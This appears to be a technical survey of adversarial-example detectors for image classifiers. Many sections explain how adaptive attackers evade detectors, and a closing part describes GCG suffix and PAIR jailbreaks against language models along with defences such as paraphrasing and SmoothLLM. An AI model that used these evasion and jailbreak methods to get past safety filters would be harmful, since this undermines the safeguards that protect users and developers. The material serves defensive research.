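An attacker can get past the detector without knowing about it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) made ordinary attacks stronger without taking the detector into account. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they raised the confidence setting κ above the 10 that Xu's group had used. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled the network and got past the detector.

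| κ | Any wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 30 | 78 | 6 |
| 50 | 96 | 94 |
| 70 | 100 | 100 |

The detector measures how much the classifier's output changes when an image is squeezed. At high κ, the perturbation is strong enough to survive squeezing, so the squeezed copies receive the same wrong label as the original and the score stays low.

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, which fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their MNIST results. On CIFAR-10, a basic iterative attack got every picture past the detector by changing each pixel by at most 0.07 of the range from black to white, a little over twice the usual limit. On MNIST's handwritten digits, feature squeezing forced the same attack to change pixels by up to 0.9 of that range, and Sharma and Chen acknowledge that these changes are clearly visible.

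### Rotations, shifts and mirror images

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) rotated and shifted each image and caught nearly 99% of adversarial examples from attackers who were unaware of the detector. Against white-box attackers, who know the detector's design, they chose the transformations at random and caught around 70%.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, criticised that design because it feeds the outputs into a second trained network, which an attacker can fool along with the first. They instead used the KL divergence between the first network's output on a picture and its output on the mirror image. In a test on Carlini-Wagner images, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and an Inception-ResNet, the area under the ROC curve was close to 1,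 meaning that a random adversarial picture almost always scored higher than a random clean one. Raising κ from 0 to 8 greatly weakened two rival detectors but not this one.

Surprisingly, mirroring helps detect adversarial pictures even though the network saw mirrored pictures throughout its training. Bahat and colleagues explain that such training rewards the network for labelling each version of a picture correctly, but does not require it to give both versions the same output. An adversarial picture was not in the training set, so the network was not trained on either of its versions. In a test with two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mirroring and one without, the detector worked about equally well on both.

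They also report that a targeted attacker who knows how the detector works can bypass it only by visibly distorting the image. But they tested mainly the Carlini-Wagner attack and left out their results for PGD, calling PGD much weaker and easy to detect. A later comparison on another network, described below, suggests the opposite for a close relative of PGD.

### Sixty small rotations

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector for naval surveillance. They trained a network on 15 classes, such as submarines, lighthouses and container ships, and attacked it with the one-step method at ε = 0.01. Their detector tracks only the network's confidence in the label it first gave. It rotates the picture in steps of 0.5 degrees up to 30 degrees, and flags the picture if that confidence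 changes too much at any of the 60 angles.

"Too much" means more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average change for clean pictures. For a half-degree rotation, this cutoff is about 3.7 percentage points, based on the paper's figures. More than three-quarters of the adversarial pictures used to develop the method changed by more than 5.6 points at that angle, so even a barely visible rotation separates most of them from clean pictures. In one example, rotating the picture by half a degree cut the network's confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to 13%.

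On 2,000 new pictures, the detector judged these shares correctly, in per cent:

| Transformation | Adversarial pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3 | 97 |
| Shear (slanting the picture) | 90 | 100 |
| Shrinking | 85.3 | 100 |
| Shifting | 93.7 | 100 |

The perfect scores on clean pictures need some caution. For the smallest shift, the cutoff works out at about 11 percentage points, but at least one clean picture in the development set changed by 75 points, so the detector would have flagged it. Telling a lighthouse from a submarine is also easier than choosing among 1,000 classes that include many similar dog breeds, so clean outputs were less likely to change in this test. The group tried only the one-step attack.

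### Changing the expression on a face

A detector can also change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) argue that adding a slight smile shouldn't change whom a face recognition system identifies, but may well disrupt a perturbation fitted to exact pixels. Their detector encodes the picture as a list of numbers from which a generative model, StyleGAN2, can redraw it. It then shifts those numbers slightly in a direction that changes something inessential, such as the smile, the angle of the head or the colour of a cat's fur, and compares the classifier's outputs on the redrawn copies. They report detecting 90–100% of adversarial examples on three datasets, including faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with few false alarms.

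Part of the effect may come from purification rather than from the smile, because redrawing a picture from a compact code removes much of its fine detail even if the style stays the same. The method also needs a generator trained on the right kind of picture, and someone has to decide which features are inessential. Fur colour, for example, is irrelevant for telling cats from cars but may matter for telling breeds of cat apart.

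### Which transformation catches which attack?

The figures for these detectors are hard to compare because the networks, attacks and thresholds differed. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested many transformations under the same conditions, using Inception v3, ImageNet photographs and the KL divergence. The test set had 360 clean pictures and 120 from each of three attacks. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged.

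| Transformation | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | One step | Basic iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 9 | 100 | 78 | 32 |
| Mirror image | 12 | 99 | 80 | 41 |
| Rotation by 10° | 13 | 96 | 78 | 52 |
| Rotation by 30° | 27 | 93 | 83 | 79 |
| Enlargement by a fifth | 11 | 100 | 75 | 8 |
| 16 brightness levels | 33 | 100 | 41 | 9 |
| Removing the finest detail | 8 | 98 | 84 | 13 |
| Maximum filter | 21 | 96 | 71 | 88 |

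Almost any transformation catches the Carlini-Wagner attack, even a one-pixel shift, so a paper that tests only this attack could make nearly any transformation look excellent. *Feature-Filter* (2021) illustrates this risk. Its proposed method, removing fine detail, catches 98% of Carlini-Wagner images here but only 13% of those made with the basic iterative method.

Mirroring misses 59% of the images made with the basic iterative method, which conflicts with the finding by Bahat's group that the closely related PGD is easy to detect. Liu's perturbation budget may explain part of the difference. The paper calls ε = 0.1 a low perturbation level, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 26 of the 256 brightness levels, three times the usual budget. With a budget that large, an iterative attack can push an image deep into the wrong class.

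Some of these images were more stable than clean images. With 16 brightness levels, their average KL divergence was 0.014, compared with 0.062 for clean images. In this test, the detector flagged a third of the clean images and only 9% of the adversarial ones, so a flagged image was more likely to be clean than an unflagged one.

Stronger transformations catch more of the attacks that push an image far into the wrong class, but they also damage clean images. Increasing the rotation from 10 to 30 degrees raised detection of the basic iterative method from 52% to 79% but doubled the false alarms. No single transformation did well on every measure. Liu and colleagues chose each threshold using both clean and adversarial images, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do, so the results probably look better than they would in practice.

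In their tests, shifting flagged 7% to 12% of clean photographs, depending on the distance, whereas Mekala's group had reported no false alarms for it.

### Combining several transformations

If each transformation misses different attacks, using several should help, but how much depends on how the detector combines their results. Liu and colleagues report that a group led by Nesti compared detectors that use a single transformation with detectors that take a vote among several in 2021. Suppose nine transformations each independently catch 60% of attacks and flag 10% of clean pictures. A detector that flags a picture when any one of the nine does would catch practically every attack, but would also flag 61% of clean pictures. A detector that requires at least five of the nine would catch 73% of attacks and flag fewer than 0.1% of clean pictures.

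Results from different transformations aren't independent in practice, so voting helps less than it would if they were. A clean photograph that the network misclassifies when rotated is likely to be misclassified when shifted or slanted too, and a perturbation that survives one of these transformations will often survive the others.

Liu and colleagues combined nine KL scores with a small neural network, AdvJudge, which classifies the picture as adversarial or not. It detected 94% of the attacks, and 92% of its alarms were correct. This is clearly better than any single transformation, but they trained and tested AdvJudge on the same three attacks. It is also the kind of trained detector that Bahat's group avoided because attackers can fool it.

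### How many alarms are real?

A detector's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how reliable its alarms are in use, because half of a typical test set consists of attacks. Mekala's rotation detector catches 79.3% of adversarial pictures and flags 3% of clean ones. If one picture in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 pictures would include 100 attacks and 99,900 clean pictures. The detector would catch about 79 of the attacks and flag 2,997 of the clean pictures, so only 2.6% of its alarms would be real.

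In general, if π is the share of attacks among all inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = π·d / ( π·d + (1 − π)·f )

Mekala and colleagues overlook this when they state their rule that a picture which triggers the rotation test is adversarial with 79.3% confidence. That figure is the share of attacks that trigger the test. About 96% of the pictures that triggered it in their balanced test set were adversarial, while 2.6% would be adversarial in the example.

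Catching more attacks would hardly raise the rotation detector's share of real alarms. Even if it caught every attack, only 3.2% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one clean picture in 1,260. The other detectors compare as follows, under the same assumption of one attack per 1,000 pictures.

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | Clean flagged (%) | Alarms that are real (%) |
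|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, higher threshold | 61.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST, higher threshold | 78.8 | 0.4 | 16 |
| AdvJudge, ImageNet | 94 | about 8 | 1.1 |

AdvJudge has the highest detection rate and the lowest share of real alarms. (The paper doesn't give its false-positive rate directly; the 8% follows from the other figures and the equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures.)

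A perfect score on clean pictures doesn't show that a detector's alarms are reliable either, unless the test was very large. Mekala's detector for shifts flagged none of the clean pictures in its test, which apparently numbered 1,000. Its true false-alarm rate could still be up to 0.3% at 95% confidence, and at that rate fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

Alarms that are mostly false can still be useful if responding to them takes little effort, such as running a slower check or asking for another photograph. If one picture in 1,000 is an attack, the rotation detector would reduce that to about one in 4,700 among the pictures it lets through. Xu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an online classifier could also use alarms to identify malicious clients. The rotation detector should raise about three alarms for a client who sends 100 ordinary pictures and about 79 for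 one who sends 100 adversarial pictures.

The operator might notice an attack before it succeeds, since feature squeezing flagged 20–25% of failed attempts. For each colour dataset, though, the figure is based on fewer than 30 failures. Counting alarms would also be unfair to an honest client whose pictures are all unusual.

### Clean pictures that behave like attacks

False alarms are more likely for clean pictures that are themselves sensitive to small shifts, especially those that differ most from the training set. One clean photograph in Liu's study scored 2.23 under rotation, about five times the threshold for a 10-degree turn, and AdvJudge gave it a 99.8% probability of being adversarial.

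*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) explains why a detector responds similarly to such pictures and to attacks. It uses the stability of a network's answer under transformation to measure confidence, the probability that the answer is right. A network that recognises an object by features it has learned well should also recognise the mirror image. If its answer depends on incidental details of the exact pixels, a small transformation may change that answer, whether an attacker added those details or they arose by chance.

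Bahat's group therefore set out to detect both kinds of error. In their ImageNet tests, unattacked photographs that the network misclassified tended to score higher than those it classified correctly, but lower than adversarial pictures. In a system that reads medical scans, rejecting a misread scan is useful whatever caused the mistake, because a doctor can look at it instead. Counting every flagged clean picture as a false alarm makes the detector look worse than it is in that setting. If the aim is to block a client or report an attack, however, flagging a clean picture is a false alarm even when the network has misclassified it.

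Such a detector still misses many of the network's mistakes on clean photographs. The ImageNet network in Xu's tests mislabels about 32% of all clean photographs, and the detector flagged 8.3% of all clean photographs. Even if every flagged photograph was mislabelled, the detector caught only about a quarter of the network's errors.

For ordinary errors, Bahat and colleagues recommend a more elaborate detector, a small network that takes as input the logits for the original and several transformed copies. They consider this safe as long as nobody is trying to exploit it. If there are attackers, they propose using the simple KL score to remove adversarial pictures before they reach the small network. But they warn that an attacker could then target the small network itself, trying to make it reject pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

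## Can such a detector withstand an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows about a detector has a harder task than fooling the classifier alone. The attacker must find a picture x′ within the perturbation budget that the network mislabels and whose detector score s(x′) is at or below the threshold τ, so the detector treats it as normal.

The usual approach is to put both demands into one objective and search for a picture that makes it small:

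(distance from getting a wrong label) + λ · max( s(x′) − τ, 0 )

The second term disappears once the detector accepts the picture, and λ sets how much weight it gets until then.

This often works because a picture has thousands of pixel values, and the two demands rarely pull in exactly opposite directions. Suppose one direction moves the picture fastest towards a wrong label, another raises the detector's score fastest, and the angle between them is θ. The attacker can remove the part of the first direction that lies along the second. A small step in what remains leaves the score roughly unchanged and makes sin θ of the progress of an unrestricted step. At 60 degrees that is 87%, and at 10 degrees it is 17%. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the detector hardly slows the attacker unless its score rises almost in step with the wrong label. (This covers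 single small steps and doesn't guarantee that a whole attack succeeds.)

### Ten detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six did worse than their designers believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks designed to evade them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

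One of the ten detectors reads the network's inner layers and caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version obtained caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. An attack that took the detector into account had to change CIFAR-10 images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.227, compared with 0.169 without the detector, and people still couldn't see the change.

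Some supposed signs of an attack were properties of the dataset. One detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a handwritten digit are almost always black, so an attack that changes them stands out. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector was based on the assumption that adversarial pictures produce unusual features inside the network, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of them looked more typical than the originals by that measure.

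A third defence blurred each picture slightly before classifying it, which corrected 80% of the low-confidence adversarial digits. But blurring is the same kind of calculation as the network's own layers, so the attackers treated it as an extra layer and needed no larger perturbation than before.

The most effective detector tests consistency by altering the network instead of the picture. It runs the network many times on the same picture, switching off random units each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of attacks not designed to evade it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, a result that alone would have made it look fairly robust. They traced their attack's failure to its objective, whose size varied too much for the search to work. Their second objective asked many randomly altered versions of the network to agree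 on the wrong label, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbation had to be about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but it was still invisible.

Sometimes an attacker can evade a detector without taking it into account. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of a picture's neighbours grows with distance, using the network's internal features. In a d-dimensional space, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ, and the measure estimates d. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial pictures and proposed the measure as a way to study them, not as a defence. They also tried an adaptive attack, which never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attribute this failure to the gradient, which is computed from the current nearest neighbours even though these change as the picture is altered.

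In 2018, high-confidence adversarial examples got past the detector even though they were made without taking it into account. Changes of at most 0.015 per pixel cut the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of these examples as benign, compared with 98% of clean pictures.

### Demands that conflict

Detection could still work if whatever produces the wrong label also raises the score. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look for such a link in the way a network's logits change when they add random noise to the picture. Let y be the label that the network gives to x, and let Z_c be the logit for class c. For every other class z, they compute

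g_z = average over noise η of [ ( Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η) ) − ( Z_z(x) − Z_y(x) ) ]

The detector measures how much class z gains on class y when noise is added to a picture. It compares this gain with its usual value and spread on clean pictures for the same two classes, and flags the picture if any class gains too much.

Slight noise hardly affects clean pictures, but it partly undoes an attack, usually by making the true class more probable. Roth and colleagues describe the adversarial picture as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. The noise can have this effect without restoring the right label. In their plots of the average probabilities, the true class gained but never became the most likely, so the destruction rate would not have captured most of the effect.

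Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the effect either. The adversarial pictures were on average further from the nearest boundary than clean pictures, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples at ε = 8/255 and flagged 0.2% of clean pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were adversarial, about a third of the pictures it flagged would be adversarial, a far larger share than for the detectors in the previous section. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

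Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and built perturbations to work on average over 100 noisy copies. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean pictures flagged. More than a quarter of these attacks therefore evaded the detector, although Roth and colleagues state that an attacker aware of the defence can't do so.

An attacker can make an adversarial picture keep its label under random noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class. To counter this, *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, by Hu and colleagues, requires a picture both to keep its label under noise and to lie close to another class, as clean pictures do. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

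However, the two requirements are compatible, because clean pictures satisfy both. A small deliberate change can alter a clean picture's label, but random noise rarely does. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.3 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 5.5, or 18 times that distance, but hardly any of it points towards the boundary. Its component in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the noise changes the label about once in 740 draws. The attacker needs a mislabelled picture with both properties, which is a narrower target than before, but the geometry doesn't rule it out.

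### Imitating a clean picture

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, argue that Roth's group gave its informed attacker the wrong goal. The attacker sought adversarial pictures that withstand noise, when it should have sought ones that respond to noise as clean pictures do. Hosseini's group recorded the average logits of clean pictures in each class, with and without noise, and searched for adversarial pictures whose logits matched both averages.

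They also trained three detectors of their own on the same logits. They trained one on ordinary attacks and another on the imitations, and retrained the third for 25 rounds, each time on new examples built to evade it. The table gives the percentage of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures each detector caught at ε = 8/255, with thresholds that flag 5% of clean pictures.

| Detector | Attack ignores it | Attack withstands noise | Attack imitates clean pictures | Attack also targets this detector |
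|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's test | 99.9 | 48.8 | 2.2 | – |
| Trained on ordinary attacks | 100 | 93.5 | 1.6 | – |
| Trained on imitations | – | – | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1 | 2.9 |

At this threshold, a detector that flagged pictures at random would catch 5% of the attacks. Each detector caught fewer than 5% of the pictures from the final attack against it, so adversarial pictures looked more normal to the detector than clean ones did. The same had happened to feature squeezing on CIFAR-10.

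Retraining against the previous attack greatly improved detection of that attack, but gave almost no protection against the next one. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one network and one small dataset, with 1,000 new adversarial pictures per round of retraining. But the evidence refutes the claim that Roth's test withstands an informed attacker.

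In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues published attacks that circumvented thirteen recent defences, including Roth's test and Hu's detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that they thought Roth's test rested on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

### A robust detector would imply a robust classifier

There is also a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier from it, though the classifier might be too slow to be practical.

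Here a detector is a system that either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a clean picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- For every picture within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

Given a picture x̂, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If there is none, it guesses.

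Now suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted picture x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

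so x′ is within ε of x. The detector accepts x′ and is robust at that distance, so its label for x′ must be correct. The classifier is therefore right about every picture within ε/2 of x.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, with valid messages in place of clean pictures. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages.

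The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any picture with a differently labelled picture within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepted a picture x̂ within ε of x but gave it the wrong label. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every picture within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this is a contradiction. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the argument works only if a midpoint exists, which the usual norms guarantee and some metrics don't. The detector also rejects clean pictures near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean pictures can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

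### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible, comparing a detector's claimed result at ε with the best robust classifier known at ε/2. He calculates the detector's result by subtracting from 100% the rates of missed attacks, flagged clean pictures and mislabelled clean pictures. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best of the time. One detector's claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied 67% at a distance where the best had 54%.

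Roth's test was one of the two exceptions, since Tramèr's figure for it is 66%, below the 79% of the best classifier. That figure seems to come from the experiments with an informed attacker. Against unaware attackers, the test missed 0.9% of attacks, flagged 0.2% of clean pictures and mislabelled 3.8% of them. Subtracting these errors from 100% leaves about 95%, far above 79%, so the headline result would have failed the check. The more cautious result passed, yet Hosseini's attack still reduced detection to about 2%. Passing the check is therefore little evidence of robustness, although failing it is still a good reason for suspicion.

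The theorem covers only detectors that work against every perturbation within the budget. Most of the 14 papers tested a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A detector can catch 99% of attacks by people who don't know about it without implying anything about classifiers. The theorem only shows how strong a claim it is to extend that figure to all attacks.

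The theorem still allows detection to be the easier task. The classifier's search may be far too slow to run, so an efficient detector could exist without an efficient classifier. Tramèr doubts this gives much hope, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers confined to one area), because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

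The factor of two also helps the defender. Among defences with mathematical proofs of robustness, the best classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, while a detector had 37% at 8/255. If rejecting a picture is acceptable, the detector withstands perturbations twice as large with almost the same accuracy.

### Keeping the transformation secret

The theorem's definition of robustness counts every evasive picture, even one that no attacker could find. A defender with a secret only needs to make such pictures hard to find. Athalye and colleagues' assumptions about what every attacker knows also allow the defender to keep a key secret.

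The best recent evidence on secrecy concerns files rather than pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to send attachments to the right specialised malware scanner, so an attacker who fools Magika may avoid the scanner that would have caught the file. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and the version in Gmail was the same as the public one. In a test approved by Google, the researchers got a malicious file through to their own account.

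They then tried to defend a private version of the model. Retraining alone reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks built on one other copy from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained several copies and built attacks to fool all of them at once recovered most of the lost success rate.

The researchers next kept secret which parts of the file the model reads. This stopped most attacks built on a single copy of the model, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 copies, using different guesses about those parts, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attackers could also reduce the number of copies they needed by sending test files and using the answers to narrow down the secret.

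The defence that held up best scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, using a secret key, and the model learns to classify the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the model with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of those successes were ordinary errors. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the defence into Gmail. The defence doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key and the model, or who can send very many queries.

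A secret rotation is much weaker than scrambling with a secret key. A detector that picks an angle between −30 and 30 degrees in half-degree steps has only 121 options. Adding more wouldn't help much because, as with the earlier random defences, the picture has to stay recognisable, so one perturbation can work for nearly all of them. Scrambling with different keys produces inputs with little in common, so an attacker learns little about one key from an attack built for another.

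It may be hard to do the same with photographs. Extra rounds of AES sharply reduced accuracy even on file types, and Nasr and colleagues say accuracy might fall more on harder tasks with subtler patterns. They also tested a secret in front of a classifier, so their results don't show how well a consistency detector with secret transformations would do.

### Limits on what the attacker can do

Limiting queries helps against an attacker who learns by trial and error. A detector also makes each trial riskier, because repeated alarms can reveal which client is attacking. But the attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, and an attacker who develops the image on a substitute model may need to send only the finished version.

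Attackers can also learn how a detector works by querying it. *Beware the Black-Box* examines whether someone who doesn't know what kind of test Roth's detector uses could still evade it by querying the system and adapting. The attacks on Magika suggest that attackers can learn at least simple secrets this way.

An attacker who prints an object needs a larger perturbation to allow for changes in angle and lighting. But preparing for these changes also makes the wrong label more stable under rotation, rescaling and noise, and a consistency detector treats stable labels as normal. The network that classified the printed turtle as a rifle would probably still do so after the detector rotated the photograph slightly. A detector that relies on small rotations should therefore work better against digital attacks that don't account for it than against physical attacks built to survive a moving camera.

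Malicious files must still open and run after the attacker has altered them. When Nasr's group followed the rules of seven common formats, they had to change up to 13 bytes to fool Magika 90% of the time, compared with about five when they ignored those rules. Following the rules made the attack harder, but with enough changes it still succeeded on every file.

### Attackers who don't adapt, and the price of adapting

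Many real attackers may never try to evade the detector. Nasr and colleagues point out that very few people are known to have used gradient-based attacks to harm a production system, usually because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. This supports using a detector that catches only attacks by people unaware of it, since those may be most of the attacks.

It also weakens the case, because the easier ways may not involve adversarial perturbations. Someone who wants a filter to accept a forbidden picture can try different pictures, or change the contrast, until the filter accepts one. Such mistakes are closer to a network's ordinary errors, which consistency detectors catch less reliably than Carlini-Wagner examples. Even an attacker who ignores the detector may evade it with a strong attack, as the high-confidence examples evaded the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

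If attackers adapt, the detector may still make their work harder. Athalye and colleagues don't count extra computing time as robustness, but Nasr and colleagues use a more practical standard, under which a defence succeeds if the component it protects is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack. Training 4,096 models takes far more effort than downloading one, and an attacker who would have to train that many may look for a flaw in the malware scanner instead.

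Published figures don't measure this effort well. Most papers on images report how much larger the perturbation had to be, but a fivefold increase barely hinders the attacker if people still can't see the change. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting bytes, since a malware writer can change thousands of bytes as long as the file still works.

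## Does the same signal work for language and vision-language models?

Small changes to a prompt break many attacks on language models, but mainly those that depend on an optimised string of nonsense. Manipulative prompts written in ordinary language survive these changes much better. In vision-language models, compression disables some adversarial images but not others, and slight noise can affect an attacked image less than a clean one.

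### Altering a prompt but not its meaning

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can rotate a prompt, so defenders use other changes that ought to leave its meaning alone:

- Random character edits insert, replace or delete a few letters, like typing errors.
- Paraphrasing has a second language model reword the prompt.
- Retokenisation keeps every letter but splits the text into different tokens, such as "study" and "ing" instead of "studying".

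These defences mostly target jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. A well-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to such a request and keeps replacing tokens in the suffix, using gradients and random search, until the model answers. The suffix is usually gibberish.

Such a suffix works because of its exact tokens. Changing one letter can split a token into several others, so the model no longer receives the sequence the search found. Similarly, the shifted perturbation in the toy classifier failed because it no longer matched the weights.

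A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a story. A few typing errors or a good paraphrase leave that meaning intact. A useful model has to understand misspelt and reworded requests, which also helps the jailbreak survive these changes.

Early tests on small open models showed that these changes were promising but had side effects. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

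| Model | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't make Alpaca safe, because Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request even without the suffix.

Retokenisation was less effective, cutting the suffix's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna but raising it from 70% to 78% on a third model, Falcon. Even without a suffix, Vicuna answered 11% of harmful requests after retokenisation, up from 6%. A transformation can therefore cause failures by itself in text, as rotation does in images. Jain and colleagues suspect this happens because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests only when they are split into their usual tokens.

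An attacker can also target the paraphraser. When asked to paraphrase a prompt the group had found, another model returned a ten-token adversarial string exactly. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about any defence that relies on a second model, which may need a defence of its own and also adds computation.

A filter can catch nonsense text without transforming it. In Jain's tests, a filter that flagged text with low probability under a language model caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

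### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on the fragility of these suffixes, borrowing the vote from randomised smoothing. It has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix is or whether there is one.
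3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Use an automatic judge, such as a list of refusal phrases, to decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them at random. Otherwise, return one of the other answers at random.

Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Replacing random characters in more than six copies of the prompt brought both rates below 1%. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

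The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a fluent prompt until the target complies. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character edits as only moderately effective against such prompts and proposes edits that preserve meaning instead.

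Robey and colleagues calculate how likely the vote is to stop a suffix, but they have to assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds if fewer do.

In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about 9 of them in the suffix. If the attack fails once at least 8 suffix characters change (k = 8), a single edited copy stops it about 78% of the time, and a vote among ten copies stops it about 99% of the time. Editing 5% changes only 8 characters, all of which would have to fall in the suffix. A single copy then stops the attack less than 1% of the time, and the vote almost never does. The vote strengthens whichever result is more common among the copies, so it helps only if q, the share of characters edited, is large enough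 that a single copy usually stops the attack.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once k or more of its characters change. Randomised smoothing needs no such assumption about the attack. Taken literally, the assumption is false if a second suffix of the same length also works and differs from the first in k or more characters. Random edits would almost never produce that second suffix, so a guarantee that allows for rare exceptions would be more realistic. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM. For a fluent prompt, the assumption may not hold for any small k.

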